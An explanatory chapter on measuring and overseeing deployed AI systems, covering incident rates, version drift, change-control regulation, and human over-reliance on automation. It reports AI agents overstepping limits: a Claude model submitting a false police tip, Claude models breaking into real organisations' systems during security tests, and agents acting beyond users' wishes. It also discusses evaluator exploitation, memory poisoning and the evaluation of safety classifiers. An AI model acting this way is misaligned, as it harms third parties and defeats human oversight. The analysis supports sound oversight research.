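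Sometimes a log records a failure from the first day, but nobody reads it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was working through an automated test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as though it might have some and submitted it.

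Anthropic found the fake tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and it never reached the unit that vets such information. The department still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests.

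None of the immediate signals would have helped here. The form was valid and the website accepted it, so technically the task had succeeded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that the test's instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. It says the tip surfaced in a review of old test records, which started in July with the cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones last. That order was reasonable, but it made the delay depend on an earlier guess about which tests were dangerous.

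A simple software rule could have shortened the wait by alerting a person whenever an agent sent data to a website outside an approved list, regardless of what the data contained. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems accurate, but in Philadelphia the spam filter and the police's own procedures did much to limit the impact.

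### Incidents need a denominator

To turn a count of errors into a rate, engineers need the exposure, meaning how much the system did, such as the number of requests, tool calls or hours of work. If the shop logs 30 serious refund errors in 300,000 requests in June and 45 in 600,000 requests in December, the error rate has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000, even though the count has risen. Pan and colleagues complain that organisations rarely record exposure for AI systems. They use published accounts of incidents to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

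The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found four in all, or one in 120 million. Most of the added records probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models were safer than first thought. One in 47,000 is much closer to the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to run another such test.

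The count also depends on how well people search. The first search missed a set of records with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation group. Those records contained the fourth case, from January. In the larger search, a simple scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. It found all four known cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate precisely what share of serious cases the search catches.

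### From a failure log to a repair

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). They record each failure, find its cause, make a repair and check whether the failure comes back. Pan and colleagues apply this procedure to AI systems, where a repair might mean retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening a guardrail. They classify causes at four levels: a technical component, the agent's loop of deciding and acting, its compliance with rules and permissions, and the organisation around it. One incident can involve several levels. For example, when an agent escapes from a security test, it has found a gap in the network and ignored a limit, and the people running the test have failed to supervise it.

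Suppose the clerk at the shop, while labelling cases each day, finds 12 wrong refusals in a month, all after slow deliveries. The log entry links to the 12 traces, which show that the model counted from the order date each time, even though the order record included the delivery date. The engineers change the software so that ordinary code calculates the days since delivery and gives the model the result. They add the 12 cases to the test set and rerun it. Then they watch new requests that follow slow deliveries. If 300 of these had no date errors, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors after slow deliveries below about 1%. A sample of 300 error-free requests of all kinds would provide very little evidence about this fault, because few of them would involve a slow delivery.

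Engineers should also explain temporary fixes in the log, as Anthropic's third fault shows. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic found that this routine could return badly wrong results with some batch sizes and model configurations. The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

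## What happens to the evidence when the system is updated or keeps learning?

Test results hold only for the exact combination of model, prompt, tools, data and settings that the engineers tested. When Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround in August 2025, their earlier results no longer described the software customers were using. Pan and colleagues write that the evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change, and they want engineers to record every change and retest whatever it affects.

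The refund component's 4% error rate therefore belongs to one configuration, which can change in at least seven ways.

| What changes | Example at the shop | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | A general model name starts pointing to a newer version | The supplier |
| The available models | The supplier retires the old model and the shop has to move | The supplier |
| The serving software | A new safety filter blocks messages that mention an injury | The supplier |
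| The prompt | An engineer adds a sentence about wedding dresses | The shop's engineers |
| The documents it reads | Last year's Christmas return terms are still there in July | Other staff |
| Its stored memory | It saves a one-off favour to a customer as a precedent | The component |
| Its training | It learns from last month's decisions | An automatic retraining job |

The engineers who run the tests make only one of these changes themselves. They may not even hear about the others.

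### The ChatGPT study

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The table gives some of its results for GPT-4.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
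| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several searches, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The fall from 52% to 10% is entirely due to format. The June version put quotation marks around its code. These marks display the code neatly in a chat window but stop a program from running it. Without them, the June version's code was better than the March version's. The agent's apparent improvement may also be partly due to format, because the agent's software couldn't read some of the March version's correct answers.

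*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, criticised the study's first version for judging the code only by whether it ran. It also pointed out that all 500 numbers in the maths test were prime. In the article's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The article concluded that both versions were guessing, and that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its underlying capability had not.

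Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scores 84%. This is compatible with the newsletter's result, because the newsletter's test left out composites with a factor below 30. About 95% of composites in the range have such a factor, so the revised test is much easier. Most of the decline seems to come from the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer was four characters long, compared with 638 in March. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

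As the newsletter acknowledges, a change in behaviour can harm a business as much as a loss of capability. In another of the study's tests, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. If the shop's software accepted only "approve" and an update started writing "Approve", refunds would stop, although the decisions might be as good as before. A team that looked only at the overall pass rate might go back to a worse model when it only needed to make the software ignore capitalisation.

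The change on the medical questions is harder to notice because accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. But 12.2% of the answers changed, so up to 8.2% may have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. Variation between runs probably explains only part of this. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when the researchers ran the same version twice.

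### What suppliers now promise

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, warn that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. Suppliers' documented policies currently offer some protection. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company doesn't change the weights or configuration behind a model ID and gives every new version a new ID. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that developers can lock in a snapshot, a fixed version, to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Google says only that its "stable" models "usually don't change".

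Each promise has gaps. Some short names for older Claude models still point to the most recent snapshot, and Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. Anthropic also says the software around a fixed model can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. The three faults it described in 2025 were in such software, so fixing the model ID would not have protected the shop from them.

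No supplier keeps a model available indefinitely. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised ones, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to retired models fail. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 60 days later.

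A forced move to a new model can also remove a setting the shop relies on. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement, but its newer models reject any request that changes the temperature from its default. A shop that had tested at temperature zero would have to retest at the default.

### Releasing a new version of the refund component

If the shop has to make this move, the engineers first give the whole configuration one version number, covering the model ID, prompt, policy text, tool definitions, settings and rule checks. Each trace records that number. The engineers then change only the model and whatever the new model requires, so that they know what caused any new mistake.

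Next they rerun the tests that the change could affect. If they had altered only the payment tool, they could rerun only the tests for lost confirmations and double refunds. A new model or an edited prompt can affect any decision, so they need to rerun the full set. They can reuse the stored answers because what each customer is owed depends on the policy, not on the model. A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The engineers should read every regression, even if the overall pass rate has risen, because the new version may have fixed ten trivial errors and introduced an expensive one.

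OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both the old and new models, then compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. The shop can do this with live traffic in a shadow run. The old version keeps deciding refunds while the new one receives copies of the same requests, and the software records the new version's answers without acting on them. The engineers must disconnect the new version from the payment service, or some customers will get two refunds.

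A shadow run compares the two versions on the same live requests, so a clerk only has to check the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 300 of a day's 10,000 requests, and the clerk finds the following.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Only the new version is right | 180 |
| Only the old version is right | 90 |
| Both are wrong in different ways | 30 |

The new version makes 90 fewer mistakes, with a margin of error of about 32. That would reduce the error rate from 4% to about 3.1% and save $4,500 a day. The check costs $450, plus the model fees for the extra answers, compared with $2,250 for labelling 1,500 random requests. However, the shadow run can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, such as counting the return period from the order date. It also can't show how customers react to the new version, because they never see its answers.

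The shop can learn about those reactions through a staged release, which sends a small share of real traffic to the new version. At 5%, the new version would decide 500 requests a day. If its error rate were 8%, a clerk labelling 200 of its decisions a day would detect the problem in 2.3 days on average. A full release would have the same delay, because the delay depends on the number of labels, not the share of traffic. But with the staged release, the shop would have made only about 46 extra mistakes by then, costing $2,300, instead of 920 costing $46,000. The software should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that someone whom one version refused can't try again and get the other.

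Before the release, when nobody is yet attached to the new version, the engineers should write down the conditions for rolling back to the old model. They might roll back if the clerk finds 17 errors in a day's 200 labels, or if more than 1% of outputs break the required format. Rolling back doesn't recover money already paid, and it is possible only if the old model still exists.

With 60 days' notice, the shop could spend ten days on tests, seven on a shadow run and 14 on a staged release. It would then have 29 days of full operation in which it could still go back to the old model. For Claude Opus 4.5, this schedule would put the full release on Christmas Eve, a bad day for an online shop to change its refund software. The shop would do better to test possible replacements before its supplier announces a retirement.

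### When the system changes itself

Release procedures work only if someone knows a change is happening. An agent with stored memory can change with every case it handles. Suppose a clerk approves a late refund as a favour, and the agent saves a note that loyal customers may return goods after 40 days. It could apply that note to thousands of later requests, even though the model, prompt and policy have not changed since the engineers tested them.

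Pan and colleagues recommend treating memory as part of the system that engineers can test and control. Each entry should have a recorded source and confidence level, and engineers should be able to resolve conflicts between entries, let old ones expire and delete bad ones. For the shop, this means testing the component with a copy of its current memory, not an empty one. The traces should also record which entries the component read, so the team can find the refunds the note influenced after deleting it. Customers could exploit the memory too. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false memories in agents merely by sending queries.

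Retraining a component on its own decisions can create a feedback loop, in which its outputs shape its later behaviour. Suppose the shop retrains the component every month and treats a decision as correct unless the customer complained. If the 400 daily mistakes are 200 wrong approvals and 200 wrong refusals, customers might contest 150 of the refusals but none of the approvals. The training data would then label 200 wrong approvals a day as correct, but only 50 wrong refusals. The component would probably learn to approve more requests it should refuse, and those approvals would go into the next month's data.

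The test results might not reveal this, because if the answer key comes from the same records, it also marks the undeserved approvals as correct. The component's score can then rise as its decisions get worse. The shop can weaken the loop by training only on decisions that a clerk has checked against the written policy, including randomly chosen approvals. It should also keep the test cases out of the training data.

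### Approving changes in advance

This problem is harder for regulators of medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that improves through retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

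The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their expected impact

Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the protocol should set acceptance criteria beforehand, and the impact assessment covers benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks. The guidance applies both to updates that people make and to "continuous learning", where software updates the model automatically. For a program that looks for disease in X-rays, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The protocol might then require the new version to do at least as well as the old one on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

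Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A series of small updates therefore can't gradually lower the standard for later devices.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including arrangements for notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models. A plan is also hard to write for a device built on another company's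 language model, because the manufacturer can't know how the next version will differ.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and credit scoring. The shop's refund component probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

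Before release, a high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Providers of most standalone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so their plans for such changes get less outside scrutiny than an FDA plan.

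The high-risk obligations are not yet in force because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that explain how to comply.

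The shop could write its own one-page change plan. It might allow new prompts and new model versions if a week's shadow run shows no increase in mistakes. Letting the component decide exchanges as well as refunds would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

### Treating each self-made update as a repair

Advance approval becomes difficult when a system chooses its own changes. Pan and colleagues propose treating every update a system makes to itself, and keeps, as a repair. Each update would get a version number and independent tests, engineers would compare failures before and after it, and a person would confirm any consequential change. Their reasons are that an update can damage existing abilities, a higher test score can come from exploiting the evaluator, and earlier tests no longer describe the updated system.

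They don't estimate the cost, which depends mainly on how often the system changes. Suppose the shop requalifies each version with 1,500 newly labelled cases, which costs $2,250 each time. It can't keep reusing the same cases because the system may overfit to them.

| Updates | Labelling cost per year |
|---|---|
| Monthly | $27,000 |
| Weekly | $117,000 |
| Daily | About $821,000 |
| Hourly | About $19.7 million |

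The component's mistakes cost $7.3 million a year, so requalifying it every hour would cost more than twice as much as it could save.

Checking only the decisions that changed costs far less. If a daily update alters 50 of 10,000 decisions, a clerk can check those 50 for $75, or about $27,000 a year. The estimated change in the number of daily mistakes would have a margin of error of about 14. The shop can then tell whether an update made the component worse, but not whether the component was good enough to begin with.

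Small losses can also add up unnoticed. An update that adds ten mistakes a day is within that margin and could easily pass. After 30 such updates, the component would make 700 mistakes a day instead of 400, costing the shop an extra $15,000 daily. The engineers should therefore also compare each update with the last version that passed the full test, much as the FDA compares new devices with the version it originally authorised. The two versions will disagree more often as updates accumulate, so this comparison gradually becomes more expensive.

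Daily updates also leave little time to compare failures in operation, as Pan and colleagues recommend. With 200 labels a day, the shop can estimate each day's error rate only to within about three percentage points, and by then the next version is already running. The shop could instead let a separate copy of the component learn every day and release one version a month. Customers would wait longer for improvements, but the shop would run 12 full requalifications a year instead of 365 and would have a month of records for each version.

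## Do engineers trust automated results too much?

The shop relies on a clerk to label test cases, decide flagged refunds and choose between two versions' answers. All the figures based on that work depend on the clerk judging each case properly. But the clerk often sees the component's answer first, knows that it is usually right and has hundreds more cases to get through.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without enough checking. Researchers studied it in aviation and healthcare long before language models existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't detect it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. For example, a clerk makes an omission error by overlooking a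 bad refund because the AI judge passed it, and a commission error by approving $500 for a $50 jacket because the component proposed it.

### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who still have to do part of it. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the designers didn't allow for how rare the real problem is. The shop's AI judge has this weakness, since most of its flags are false alarms.

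*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much and too little trust. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See also explain why an overall level of trust can be misleading. Trust has good resolution if it changes substantially when the system's abilities do, and good specificity if it differs between the system's functions. If a clerk trusts the component "about 96%" on every request, that trust has neither. The clerk should be more wary when the component refuses a request after a slow delivery than when the request is about a wrong size.

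Experience only partly protects people from trusting automated results too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

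| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so they overstate the harm. They are still very large for people doing the job they trained for.

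### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier model, which separates safe actions from dangerous ones, decides instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people check commands.

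A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a special test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

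The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
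| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company already had the classifier and added these testers as a second check, the testers would catch six of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5.2%), raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the company started with the testers and added the classifier, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to 89.6%.

The testers caught a smaller share of the commands the classifier missed than of the commands it blocked. They caught 14.6% of the blocked commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 17 of the 116 it missed. A shortfall this large would rarely happen by chance. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless, which would explain why both the testers and the classifier missed them. A person and a model can therefore share blind spots, much as two AI judges can.

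Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may reflect who was still being tested. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and people who hurry through prompts may be more likely to reach 50 of them.

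### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic paid for the study, designed the classifier and published the result to justify a product change, so other researchers should repeat it. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but the study's conditions may have favoured the classifier.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they may reasonably have assumed that a destructive command in a test environment couldn't destroy anything important. Some approvals may show indifference rather than misplaced trust. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish people who never look from people who look at one prompt in seven. The testers also had a coding task to finish, while the classifier only had to look for danger. People do see permission prompts in the middle of other work in practice, but a reviewer whose only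 job was to find dangerous commands would probably catch more.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, and Anthropic gives none for this experiment. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. That rate is low enough to be practical, but Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

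The earlier post also describes a harder test, using 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage in such cases because they already know what they meant, which the classifier has to infer. That advantage doesn't help them spot a planted command that is dangerous under any instructions, so the six extra catches probably understate what an attentive user can add.

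Software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people down and prefers the classifier to those requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The experiment found a difference in the same direction, but here users chose their own modes. People who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work, which could account for some of the difference.

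### Why 97% approval proves little

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether they trust the agent too much, because most commands are safe.

Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. One user rejects all five, along with 25 safe commands that weren't what they wanted. Another rejects 30 safe commands as a matter of taste and approves all five dangerous ones. Both users approved 97% of the prompts, but the first user caught all the dangerous commands and the second caught none. A reviewer who rejected only the five dangerous commands would approve 99.5%.

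Users in the field reject 3% of commands. If the testers rejected ordinary commands at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject a planted dangerous one, so on average they were not approving commands blindly. After 50 prompts, however, they rejected only about 5% of the dangerous commands, close to the 3% field rate. The comparison mixes two groups of people, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but it suggests that the testers' attention was weak at the start of a session and almost gone later.

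The same product also asks users to approve Claude's plans before it starts work, and users reject 39% of them. So although they accept nearly every command, they don't accept everything the agent proposes. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has some specificity.

A likely reason is that users see plans as their responsibility and commands as Claude's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to work out who had made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Users also see a plan once, in ordinary language, and have an opinion about it, whereas a shell command may be the fortieth that day and hard to read.

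However, users also reject plans because they have changed their minds or forgotten to mention something, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that they found a mistake. Nobody has planted faulty plans to see how many users would catch, so the 39% figure is evidence that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users rely on the agent more than those who click "approve" each time, but whether they rely on it too much depends on what the agent could damage. Switching off the checks is much safer on a disposable copy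 of a project than on a machine that holds the payment password.

### More freedom and more interruptions

People who use agents a lot let them run with less manual approval, but they still pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the work Claude does between one user message and the next) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

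Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves each step can object at the next prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each step. Some of their interruptions may just replace objections they used to make at a prompt. Users also interrupt for different reasons. Claude itself classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much.

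The comparison is also between different people. It covers only users who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked the tool or had a bad experience with it would rarely reach 750 sessions. The heaviest users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

People seem to supervise AI less on more complex tasks. On Anthropic's general interface for developers, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Some customers may also have people review the finished work in ways Anthropic can't see.

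Independent data show even more resistance from users. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They objected far more often after a turn had ended. In total, users interrupted or objected on 50.2% of prompts. The rate of objections was similar even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave all the code to the agent.

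An objection rate of about one in two is hard to reconcile with blind trust. But it mostly measures reactions to visible faults in finished work, such as a misplaced button or a crash, so it doesn't show how often users accept work with faults they can't see.

### What people say about checking code

Scientists who program are useful to study because they often don't know in advance what the right result looks like. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether its output was acceptable. The table gives shares of the 506 accounts clear enough to classify, and one account could mention several checks.

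| Check reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |
| Compared it with another AI tool | 0.4% |

Running the code won't reveal that a script has dropped a tenth of the patients while merging two data sets. The respondents seemed partly aware of this. They relied only on running the code in just seven of the 59 accounts about mathematical or scientific computing, compared with 31 of the 88 about debugging. When the purpose is to get rid of an error message, running the code at least provides relevant evidence, because it shows whether the message still appears.

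The survey's most worrying result is that respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the tool's output had almost no relation to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). This confidence was higher among respondents who were more confident in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task without AI (0.30). Programming experience didn't predict which checks respondents chose, although those with less than about four years of it tended to trust the tool more than themselves.

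These accounts come from a short survey, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks that respondents mentioned, so the percentages are probably too low. For example, someone who looked at a graph must have run the code first, but may not have said so. One respondent admitted to reading less and running more as the code got longer and more complicated, which is at least consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

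Junior programmers' accounts of their own AI use are more reassuring. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They said that their choice between AI and manual work depended mainly on whether they could check the result, more than on the deadline or the difficulty. One said they used AI only for things they already knew how to do. This is a good policy, but the interviews can't show whether people followed it. The interviewees also tended to deny that they depended on AI, which is a reason to treat their accounts with caution.

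In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after they used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on a large existing program. Average trust rose after a lecture with a short exercise, and rose again after a ten-day project. Yet after the project, students stressed that a competent programmer still had to check or correct Copilot's work. About half of the students had never used Copilot and had little basis for their first answer, so the rise does not necessarily mean that they came to trust it too much.

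### What they do

There is less evidence about behaviour, and it is less reassuring. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. Security flaws are a hard test of reliance because the program usually works normally until someone attacks it. Current models may well write safer code, but a user still can't see a flaw by running the program.

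Public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, show whether anyone formally reviewed an agent's work. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents, examined 268 agent pull requests (proposed changes) that projects had merged into their code in July and August 2026. It included only projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten "stars", GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A human reviewer appeared on 45.5% of the pull requests, with a margin of error of about six points.

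Someone may still have read the other 54.5%, since the person who gave the agent its task could have checked the code and merged it without recording a review. Projects also merge some human-written changes without a second reader, so the figure isn't evidence that teams relax their standards for agents. Still, a separate human check is far from universal, even in projects that more than one person cares about.

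### Feeling faster

Engineers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the evaluation group METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task.

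Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The trial measured beliefs about speed, not correctness, so it isn't direct evidence of automation bias. But it shows people can use a tool daily for months and still be wrong about whether it helps. A shop that asked its clerks whether the refund component saved time would learn only what they believed, so it would still need to time their work.

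The slowdown METR found is not a general result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers used internal tools on an assigned task, whereas METR's developers chose tasks from projects they knew well.

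The 2025 figure is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change.

METR regards even these results as unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the tasks on which AI would have helped most were often missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It believes the true speedup is now larger than in early 2025 but can't say by how much. The first group of developers was enthusiastic too, so enthusiasm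 doesn't settle the question.

### A survey about outages

A report from October 2026 seems to show that trusting AI-written code too much can lead to incidents and outages. In *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also said 35% of AI-generated code reached live systems before their teams fully understood it. The report comes from Undo, a debugging company that benefits if companies worry about bugs they can't explain.

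The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The respondents work at large companies with complicated, critical software, where an incident in six months is likely anyway. If AI now contributes to much of the code, many incidents will involve AI-written code even if it is no worse than the rest. To show that it is worse, Undo would need to compare incidents per change for AI-written and human-written code. To show over-reliance, it would also need to know whether anyone had checked the faulty code properly.

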